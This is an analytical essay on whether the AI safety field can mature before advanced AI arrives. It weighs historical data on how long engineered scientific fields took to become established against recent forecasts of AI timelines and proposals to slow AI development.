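# Can AI safety mature in time? What the history of building scientific fields shows

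## The argument and its terms

AI safety research is work on preventing or reducing the harm that artificial intelligence systems cause. Some of it is technical. Researchers train models to do what their users intend, look inside them to learn how they reach their answers, and test them for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. Some of it concerns rules, such as when a company should hold a model back. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a definition this broad fits poorly with the way many people in the field talk. People who fear that the field will mature too late usually use the term more narrowly, for work on the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. Advanced AI here means systems that could do most human work or take over AI research itself.

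A few people began working on AI safety long before they had much to test their ideas on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit now in Berkeley, California, was founded in 2000. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues place the start of the wider community in the early 2000s. They trace it to effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally) and the study of risks to humanity's survival. Larger funding came later, when the Future of Life Institute in Boston picked 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and presented their subject as a new branch of research (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).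 *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents by 2025.

Field-building is the effort to make such a field grow through courses, career advice, fellowships, conferences, prizes, grants to newcomers, and new organizations. Most of this work takes time to have an effect. A student who joins the field this year because of a reading group may need several more years to produce research that others want. This delay raises the worry that the results of field-building will come too late to matter.

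### Four premises

Spelled out, the pessimist's reasoning goes roughly like this.

1. Engineered fields, meaning research fields that funders, governments or organizers deliberately set out to create or enlarge, have taken ten to thirty years to mature.
2. Advanced AI may arrive sooner than that.
3. AI safety is a field of that sort, and will develop at about the pace of the others.
4. Money, recruits and new organizations cannot shorten the interval by much.

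So field-building is too slow a way to make advanced AI safe.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If advanced AI were forty years away, a field that takes twenty years to mature would be ready in time. If AI safety were unlike the other engineered fields, we could learn little about it from their histories. The premise about shortening the interval can allow for some speedup. A field that needs twenty years and has five must move four times as fast as its predecessors, so even a program that doubled its speed would leave it late.

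AI safety is already under way, however, and how far along it should be by now depends on the starting date one chooses. The field is 26 years old if counted from the founding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 11 if counted from the 2015 grants.

People built the field of AI safety on purpose. In October 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum user guneyulasturker wrote that effective altruists made the first significant efforts to build it and did a fairly good job. But AI safety is usually compared with fields whose members want to build a technology, such as fusion reactors or RNA vaccines. AI safety researchers want a technology that other people build to behave well, and that technology keeps changing, so a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. On the other hand, they get a steady supply of new systems to study without paying to develop them, an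 advantage early fusion physicists lacked.

AI safety also grew up largely outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. With no departments to found or journals to wait for, the field may grow faster than the historical cases did, but it may also take longer to convince outsiders that its results are sound, which is a large part of what maturing means.

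### Established, mature, usable

"Ten to thirty years to mature" can refer to at least three different events, and people who make the argument tend to switch between them.

A field is *self-sustaining*, or established, when it can attract the money and expertise it needs without relying on one small group of people or funders. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment use the term this way in their study of the histories of ten fields that each aimed at a technology. They look for steady funding from diverse sources, many research groups seeking that funding, and a clear identity, which includes agreement on the main problems. The median time to become self-sustaining was 18 years, counted from the year somebody first deliberately pursued the technology.

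A field is *mature* when it has agreed problems, tested methods and results that outsiders can rely on. Both definitions include agreed problems, but maturity also requires the other two. For example, an engineer can use a number from a mature field to build something without knowing about the field's internal disputes.

A *usable result* is a finding or method good enough to act on by a given date, whatever the state of the field that produced it.

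Fusion research shows how far apart these events can be. Physicists have been trying since the middle of the last century to generate electricity from the reaction that powers the Sun. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* gives 1955 as the year the field became self-sustaining, though Kinniment, who made the judgment, is somewhat unsure of it. The date falls about halfway between a false report of controlled fusion in 1951, which convinced several governments that a race was on, and 1958, when several countries declassified their work. A date three years earlier or later would make no difference here.

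Seventy-one years later the field has plenty of money and people. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), from the EU's fusion agency, Fusion for Energy, counts about €20 billion that governments and investors provided or formally committed between 2022 and 2025 in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. Those five have 42 active fusion devices. American researchers have published around 50,300 fusion papers, and EU researchers nearly as many. Yet no device combines high fusion performance with the duration, repeatability and supporting technology that a power plant needs. Machines that reached high performance, including the National Ignition Facility in the US and the JET device in Britain, did so only briefly. WEST, a French device, held its plasma for 1,337 seconds in February 2025, a record for its type, but a power plant needs more than a long-lasting plasma. No company has delivered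 commercial electricity from fusion, and Evroux (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in *Nuclear fusion*, says physicists have not fully mastered the sustained reaction that practical energy would require.

A physicist could reasonably call fusion mature, because its researchers broadly agree on what they have to solve and have spent decades testing their methods. But a power company, the outsider that the field is meant to serve, could not yet order a plant. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports an industry survey of 56 firms in which 71% expected the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Firms that are raising billions have reasons to sound confident, but even if they are right, the first plant would come some 75 to 85 years after the field became established.

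One hard case cannot show that the gap is usually so long, only that becoming established guarantees very little about when the results arrive.

A single result can also come before a field is established and do much to create it. In 1993 quantum computing consisted of a few theorists supported by general physics funding, and Snodin and Kinniment judge that it could not yet sustain itself. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm with which a large enough quantum computer could break widely used forms of encryption. Nobody had a quantum computer that could run it at a useful scale, but governments could act on it as a warning. By 1996, the year in which Snodin and Kinniment count the field as established, parts of the US government were organizing workshops and calling for research proposals. RNA vaccines have a similar history. Animals had died from the side effects of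 injected RNA, and many people wrote the approach off. Two scientists spent about a decade on the problem before they found a way round it in 2005, and commercial interest followed.

The argument depends heavily on which event matters. If advanced AI will go badly unless the world has a self-sustaining AI safety field, the 18-year figure at least measures the right thing. If safety requires a mature field, the wait could be much longer, as it has been for fusion. If it requires a few usable results by a certain date, the time that fields took to become established is a poor guide. Quantum computing had such a result two years before it became established, and fusion still has no working power plant seventy-one years after it did.

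### Who believes what

The view that research capacity pays off too late resembles the argument of *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post whose author thinks that a catastrophe is plausibly only a few years away. The post cites a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders who put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities. The author runs a think tank that does this kind of work and asks readers to discount accordingly. The survey also supports the four-premise argument less than it seems to, since a respondent might rank advocacy first because research is slow, or because research is going tolerably well and politics is not. Another version of the post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, adds that nothing in it argues for stopping research, so the claim is about where the next person or dollar should go. Some of that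 dispute is about whom to recruit and has little to do with how fast fields grow. For example, guneyulasturker reports a common complaint that the field's talent pipeline is too geared to researchers and serves other people poorly. Advocates also need training, and somebody has to build the organizations that employ them.

In a 2022 post, Chris Leong drew the opposite lesson from the same delays, arguing that long lags are a reason to start early. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why one might think so. Suppose a newcomer needs 4 years before doing useful work, and advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or 12. Someone who starts today gets no useful years in the short case and 8 in the long one, an average of 4. Someone who starts two years from now gets none or 6, an average of 3. Waiting loses two useful years in the long case and nothing in the short case, when the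 newcomer would not have been ready anyway. Someone unsure when advanced AI will arrive therefore has reason to recruit now rather than later.

The pessimist can accept all of this, because she is comparing field-building now with direct work now, not with recruiting later. The usual case for field-building is that it multiplies your impact. *Now what?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this with some irony as a pyramid scheme, in which you double your impact by bringing in two people like yourself. The post adds that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. The multiplier also depends on how much time is left. A researcher who carries on working gets *T* years of research done. If she stops to train two others, who become productive after a lag of *L* years, they get 2(*T* − *L*) years done between them, which is more only if *T* is greater than 2*L*. With a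 four-year lag, *T* must be more than eight years.

When the date is treated as uncertain again, the choice becomes very close. With even odds of 3 and 12 years, recruiting yields 8 expected years of research and carrying on yields 7.5. If the chance of the short case rises to 60%, recruiting yields 6.4 and carrying on yields 6.6. That shift of ten percentage points, much smaller than the usual disagreement between forecasters, reverses the answer, and so does a change of a few months in the lag. The calculation also counts every year of research equally. Someone who thinks that work matters most when time is short would lean further towards doing it herself.

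Anyone who expects advanced AI to take several more decades can accept every claim about how fast fields develop and still see no emergency. Others question where the sense of emergency comes from. According to the hosts' summary of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed portrays AI safety as a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency. This is an incomplete objection to short timelines, because a community can have social reasons for believing that advanced AI is near and still be right. But it gives outsiders a reason not to count a hundred worried people who read the same forums as a hundred independent opinions.

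Some people consider the field's maturity beside the point. *Have we already lost?*, a series of LessWrong posts, describes a 2024 plan that its author associates with Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, rather than with the field as a whole. The planners wanted to gain time, partly by developing tests of what models can do, which would help build political will. They also wanted techniques for aligning or controlling the systems that already existed. Finally, they wanted to scope out research that was not yet feasible, such as mechanistic interpretability (working out in detail how a model computes its answers), so that AI systems might one day do it. Only this last item resembles ordinary field-building, and even there the planners hoped that machines would do much of what a new generation of researchers would otherwise do.

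*Have we already lost?* reports that people largely carried out the plan, but that it still did not go as they had hoped. Its second part gives several reasons, including that AI progress has been consistent with the faster timelines and that many companies wrote safety policies much weaker than the one pioneered by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic then loosened its own policy. Better science would not obviously have prevented this, because even a usable result only helps if someone is willing to use it, and the companies were free not to.

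## Forecasts of how much time is left

The pessimist's second premise is that advanced AI may arrive before a young field has had the ten to thirty years it needs to mature. Published forecasts run from 2027 to well past 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing people within a year. The group forecasts when AI will reach three milestones. An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

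In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028, and Eli Lifland estimated the same chance by mid-2030. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027.

Most other forecasters predict when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will arrive, but they define it very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The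 news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that only matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them thought it already existed. Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to grade the prediction.

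AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, according to ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

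| Date of forecast | Respondents | Event | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (ViveUSA) | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland (AI Futures Project) | Automated coder | Medians mid-2028; mid-2030 | Unclear whether they allowed for a slowdown |
| April–May 2026 | Experts; superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Medians 2050; 2047 | If it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
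| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead (AI Futures Project) | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Development as fast as is technically feasible |
| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers (Playtech) | AGI, at the level of a well-trained person | 66% say it exists or will within five years | None |
| October 2026 | State of AI Report (Lee) | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | None |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
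| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |
| Current in November 2026 | OpenAI (The Indian Express) | AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |

The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. The same researchers gave 2047 for the automation of every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

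Different definitions explain only part of the spread. Top-expert-dominating AI has to be more capable than the panel's AGI, yet the AI Futures forecasters give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The panel gives AGI one chance in four of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives before 2100. The panel's AGI must also be on sale and fairly cheap, and most panelists must agree that it exists. These requirements might add a few years, but hardly twenty. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably over whether AI that can do AI research would quickly produce AI that can do everything else.

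The panel's 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the panel's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the later 2050s. So even the slowest recent forecast in the table gives a 40% chance of AGI within 24 years. Nearly all the forecasters here support the premise that advanced AI *may* come first, but they disagree on whether it *probably* will.

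### How forecasters get their dates

A panel survey shows how opinions vary among informed people. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the institute's panel forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A median forecast of 2050 is therefore far from a consensus. Surveys also go out of date quickly. This spring the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey had even closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

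On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, anyone can post a probability and change it the next day, so the combined forecast responds to news much faster. But the forecasters are self-selected, and they predict how a question will resolve under its exact criteria, which may differ from what a reader of the headline cares about.

Extrapolators calculate what follows if a measured trend continues, and other people can check their calculations. The August update from the AI Futures Project includes a model simple enough to run by hand. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If the gain over working without AI, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months, and the automated coder arrives when the speedup reaches 20, then the wait in months is *d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)). Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speedup of 2 and a gain that doubles every 5 months,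 which put the automated coder about 21 months away, in May 2028.

The inputs are much less certain than the formula. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup at about 4 on average. METR found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A speedup of 1.04 lengthens the wait to 44 months, or spring 2030. A speedup of 2 with a doubling time of ten months gives early 2030. The group got similar dates from trends in the length of tasks AI can do and in company revenue, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three forecasts, and they concede that they may have been biased towards the answers they already held.

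A company's target is different in kind. It tells us what OpenAI is spending money to achieve, without any probability that it will succeed.

### The November update

An investigation by METR did more than anything else to shorten the AI Futures forecasts. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, with access to staff and to test scores for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher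 moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to the blogger Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis the writer Ramez Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this rules out only one input.

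Zvi accepts the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. One investigation moved the forecast by three years, so the next could partly reverse that change.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. It seems to have done so in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the proof. AI also reached gold-medal performance at the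 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

High-profile public predictions have a quite different record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), by the anonymous AI Forecast Ledger, lists five settled predictions, of which only the Olympiad medal had come true by September. The other four were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The sample is tiny, and the site's editors picked high-profile claims. But the two records are fairly consistent, because people underestimated what AI could do on tests and overestimated how soon it would change ordinary work. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly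 expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

It is less obvious which of these the automation of AI research resembles. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. A critic quoted on the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data-center construction drove this figure, and that AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. If METR is right, that speedup is now five months ahead of the scenario.

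### The case for longer

The evidence for slower progress comes largely from the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, AI completes tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times the OpenAI figure.

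Part of this gap comes from how METR measures tasks. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might need as little as a tenth of that. Even if the whole 33-fold gap were real, it is only about five doublings, which would delay the forecast dates by 20 months at the four months per doubling that Kokotajlo assumed in April. A more serious challenge to the forecasts is the claim that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on the benchmark trend. If that continues, the dates could slip by many years, but the evidence so far is a few months of data from one company.

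In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, however well models do on tests. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from getting people to use those products. In their view, organizations, customers and regulators set the pace of the later steps. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganize around electric motors.

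The argument is persuasive about hospitals and law firms, but it applies less obviously to an AI company automating its own laboratory, which has no customers to win over. Research could still have bottlenecks, such as experiments that take a fixed time to run. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

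### Moving the deadline

Since August, the AI Futures forecasters have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They said then that they had not been clear about this before. Their 2027 forecast therefore applies if the companies keep going, and a slowdown would imply a later date.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. OpenAI later published data on how its models' basic training has improved and proposed this as a measure for pacing, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has gone further, calling for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Lifland and colleagues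 want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR was documenting Anthropic's acceleration while Amodei was asking for a slowdown. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But it suggests that endorsements of a voluntary slowdown are weak evidence that one will happen.

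Even a successful slowdown might add little time by the standards of a scientific field. If progress now runs at twice its old rate, returning to the old rate would turn one remaining year into two, which is enough time to finish a project but far too little to train a generation of researchers.

### Work that pays off in two, ten or twenty years

Suppose safety research starts now and helps only if it finishes before advanced AI arrives. The published part of Halstead's August forecast for the automated coder implies at least a 40% chance that two-year research finishes in time, and at most a 20% chance for research that takes ten or twenty years. The expert panel's forecast for AGI implies at least an 80% chance for two-year and ten-year research, and about two in three for twenty-year research. The odds differ partly because an automated coder would come before AGI.

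The two forecasts therefore differ by a factor of about two for short projects and at least four for ten-year ones. Someone who weighted them equally would give ten-year work about even odds of finishing in time, and two-year work 60 or 70%. For her, a ten-year program would be the better choice if its results were worth 50% more than those of two-year work. For someone who trusts only Halstead's August numbers, the results would have to be worth at least twice as much, and perhaps several times as much.

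Halstead has since signed the November forecast. If that forecast is right, even two-year work will probably come too late. A slowdown that added two years would let many two-year projects finish in time, but hardly any ten-year ones. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer. A funder who agreed would pay for work that could produce a usable result within months, and would keep training people in case the panel is right.

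## Comparative histories of how long fields took

The pessimist's first premise, that engineered fields take ten to thirty years to mature, rests mostly on histories in which someone reads about a field, judges when it began and when it could survive on its own, and counts the years between. Kinniment (2021), in *Self-sustaining fields literature review*, reviewed the academic work on how fields emerge, and she and Ben Snodin found no earlier study that made such estimates for fields trying to build a technology. Their own median of 18 years is the closest thing to a measurement behind the premise.

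### Ten fields, year by year

Snodin and Kinniment chose ten technologies, including AI (up to 1974), fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and solid-state batteries. The other five are genetic circuits (sets of genes that biologists design to switch one another on and off), DNA nanotechnology (tiny structures built from DNA), clean meat (meat grown from cells), atomically precise manufacturing (which would assemble objects atom by atom) and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), which aims to undo the effects of ageing. They also collected data on reusable spaceflight but left it out because, as the project's *Overview* explains, most of the work happened outside academia, a criterion that might also have excluded AI safety.

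For each field, they marked 29 factors as "on" or "off" in every year, usually from 1920 to 2020. The factor "early prototypes exist" was "on" once someone had built a device that performed at least part of the technology's function, even if it was otherwise useless. "Risk-tolerant funding" meant more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted that the work might well fail.

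They then picked two dates for each field. The origin year was when deliberate work on the technology began, not when someone first had the idea. Winston Churchill predicted in 1932 that people would grow meat without the animal, but the origin year for clean meat is around 1950, when a Dutch medical student, Willem van Eelen, began tinkering with it. The establishment year, when the field became self-sustaining, took more judgment. Kinniment chose 1956 for AI because the Dartmouth workshop that summer brought many of the researchers together for the first time. Snodin chose 2001 for DNA nanotechnology, partly because the US government had just begun a national nanotechnology program and partly because several groups seemed to be working in the field by then.

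They spent 10 to 20 hours researching most fields, and five or six on each of the two they already knew. They relied largely on Wikipedia and web searches, and skimmed the papers and books they found. They call themselves non-experts and their explanations of why each field took off speculative.

Snodin worried that, because the same person set a field's factors and its establishment year, they might have leaned towards a year in which several factors happened to switch on. When he tested how well the number of active factors predicted establishment, the fit was suspiciously good in the establishment year, though real turning points could also produce this. He then moved the establishment years at random, typically by about three years, and the relationship mostly held. The worry matters less for the premise, because an error of three years would not make a field that took twenty years look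 like one that took five.

### What the intervals imply

The eight fields that became self-sustaining took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, with a median of 18. When Snodin and Kinniment finished their study, atomically precise manufacturing and SENS were still not self-sustaining, though one had been going for 31 years and the other for 40.

Leaving out those two would make fields look quicker than they are by dropping some of the slowest. Counting them as 31 and 40 would also be wrong, because neither had finished. Statisticians call such cases *censored*, meaning we know only that the wait exceeds a certain length. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they often handle it with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Snodin also used. A censored field counts among those still waiting until observation of it ends, and then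 drops out. Each time a field becomes established, the estimator multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining fields that did not become established at that point.

Snodin gives the results rather than the steps, but the intervals are enough to reconstruct them.

| Years since origin | Fields still waiting | What happened | Share not yet established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | One established | 9/10 = 90% |
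| 16 | 9 | Two established | 90% × 7/9 = 70% |
| 17 | 7 | One established | 70% × 6/7 = 60% |
| 19 | 6 | One established | 60% × 5/6 = 50% |
| 26 | 5 | Two established | 50% × 3/5 = 30% |
| 31 | 3 | One censored | 30% |
| 40 | 2 | One censored | 30% |
| 63 | 1 | One established | 0% |

So the estimate is that 10% of fields are established by year 5, 30% by year 16, 50% by year 19 and 70% by year 26. The mean wait is the area under the curve of fields still waiting:

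(5 × 1) + (11 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.7) + (2 × 0.6) + (7 × 0.5) + (37 × 0.3) = 31.4 years

Snodin rounds this to 31. More than a third of it comes from the last term, which describes only three fields and depends heavily on clean meat. That term would be much smaller if one dated clean meat from its first sustained laboratory research, around 2000, as *Making Sense of Making Meat* does. The final drop to zero also happens only because clean meat is the last field left. Snodin warns that it doesn't mean every field reaches that point within 63 years.

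Six of the ten fields therefore took ten to thirty years, while one was quicker and three were slower. Even if the ten were a random sample of technology fields, which they are not, the true share established by year 19 could be anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths. These are also times to become self-sustaining rather than mature, so the premise of ten to thirty years, if anything, underestimates how long fields take to mature.

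The same table gives odds for a field that is already partway along. If AI safety began with the 2015 grants and is not yet self-sustaining, it is 11 years old. Ninety percent of fields were not yet established at that age, and 50% were still not established after year 19, so AI safety would have about a 44% chance (1 − 50/90) of becoming established within the next eight years and about a 22% chance within five. The table is of little use if the field began in 2000, because only three fields in the data were still not established after year 26.

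### What came before the fast ones

The five-year case deserves a closer look because anyone hoping for a shortcut will point to it. Kinniment recounts its history in *Genetic Circuits*, a set of rough working notes that she and Snodin published without vouching for every detail. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed that cells control themselves through circuits of interacting molecules. Biologists learned to cut and copy DNA in the 1970s and 1980s, and by the mid-1990s they could read a microbe's whole genome and look up its parts in a database. In 1997 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding work on hybrids of biology and computing, which brought the interested scientists together. A similar program at the Office of Naval Research paid for one of the two circuits published in *Nature* in January 2000, the year Kinniment counts the field as established.

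The five years followed more than three decades in which other people, mostly pursuing other goals, built the tools. Counting from 1961 gives 39 years instead of five. Funders can learn from this that a field can form very fast when the prior knowledge exists but nobody has yet organized the people who hold it. In five of the eight established fields, relevant advances in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years before the field was established.

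Clean meat had the reverse experience. Van Eelen worked on it on and off for decades while practicing as a doctor, and according to Kinniment's *Clean Meat*, NASA paid for some research in the 1990s because astronauts on long flights would need protein. In 2004 the activist Jason Matheny founded a nonprofit to support the work and helped persuade the Dutch government to put in about €2 million. The televised hamburger that Kinniment treats as the turning point came nine years later. For most of the 63 years, few people besides van Eelen worked on clean meat, so it is hard to call the field slow.

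Money alone does not separate the fast fields from the slow ones. All eight fields that became established had risk-tolerant funding beforehand, in some cases more than ten years before. The other two had also had it for a decade or more, and Snodin concludes that such funding isn't sufficient. But his threshold is only about $2 million a year in 2021 dollars, which AI safety passed long ago. The data show that fields with a little money often take a long time to become established, but they don't show what a hundred times as much would do.

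The established fields differed from the others in two ways. All eight had early prototypes and no strong opposition from mainstream scientists in the year they became established, while atomically precise manufacturing and SENS had opposition and no prototypes. Snodin treats this as weak evidence because he and Kinniment probably knew of those two fields through futurist circles drawn to very ambitious ideas. Several things that one might expect to matter were not necessary, including a prestigious advocate, competition between countries and a technology that captures the public's imagination.

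### Where the usual methods worked

Luke Muehlhauser studied the same history while working for a funder, the Open Philanthropy Project (now called Coefficient Giving). He chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods and that these often work. For a research field, the methods are workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centers and calls for proposals. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases much more quickly.

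Bioethics is his best example. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, philanthropists and other early funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on it. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which ran workshops and published what became the leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and their teachers' usual textbook came from the Kennedy Institute.

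Counting from the founding of the Hastings Center in 1969, that took 15 years. But Muehlhauser thinks the funders got lucky. Since 1903 the American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, so when heart transplants and research scandals raised hard cases, the courts and government commissions had nobody else to ask. In Europe, the same sort of people with the same ideas never became more than second-tier experts, because medical societies there had kept their authority over ethics.

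Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, took much longer. It started at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and joined the mainstream of academic law in the 1980s. Much of the credit goes to Henry Manne, who ran economics seminars for law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. The John M. Olin Foundation began paying for programs at elite law schools in the early 1980s, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, eight more schools followed between 1986 and 1989. That last stage was quick and fairly cheap. Conservative foundations, including Olin, put at least $4.45 million into the field from 1985 to 1989 to spread ideas that scholars had already spent three decades working out.

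Neoliberalism, the movement for freer markets, took about as long. It went from a meeting of 26 intellectuals in 1938 to the leading economic outlook in the US and Britain by 1980, with much help from businesses that stood to gain. By 2012, the Hartford Foundation had spent 30 years and $451 million building up American geriatrics. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the specialty would have grown much more slowly without that support, though no one can say how much longer it would have taken.

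The environmental movement grew the fastest of the cases in his collection and owed the least to planning. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who told Gallup that air and water pollution should get more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations gave many environmental groups their first money, but most of the support came from ordinary members. This was a public movement rather than a science, and public opinion can change faster than people can develop laboratory skills.

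One of the two kinds of failure was funding the wrong organizations. Conservative donors in the US first funded regional public-interest law firms that depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever these cost them money. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a blunt report about this for one of the foundations. The donors lost about a decade, but by the 1990s they had moved their money to national groups organized by issue, which went on to win Supreme Court cases.

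The other failure was antagonizing established scientists. Advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in the closest fields. Those scientists then shut them out. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists even threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser cautions that the two fields may have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful.

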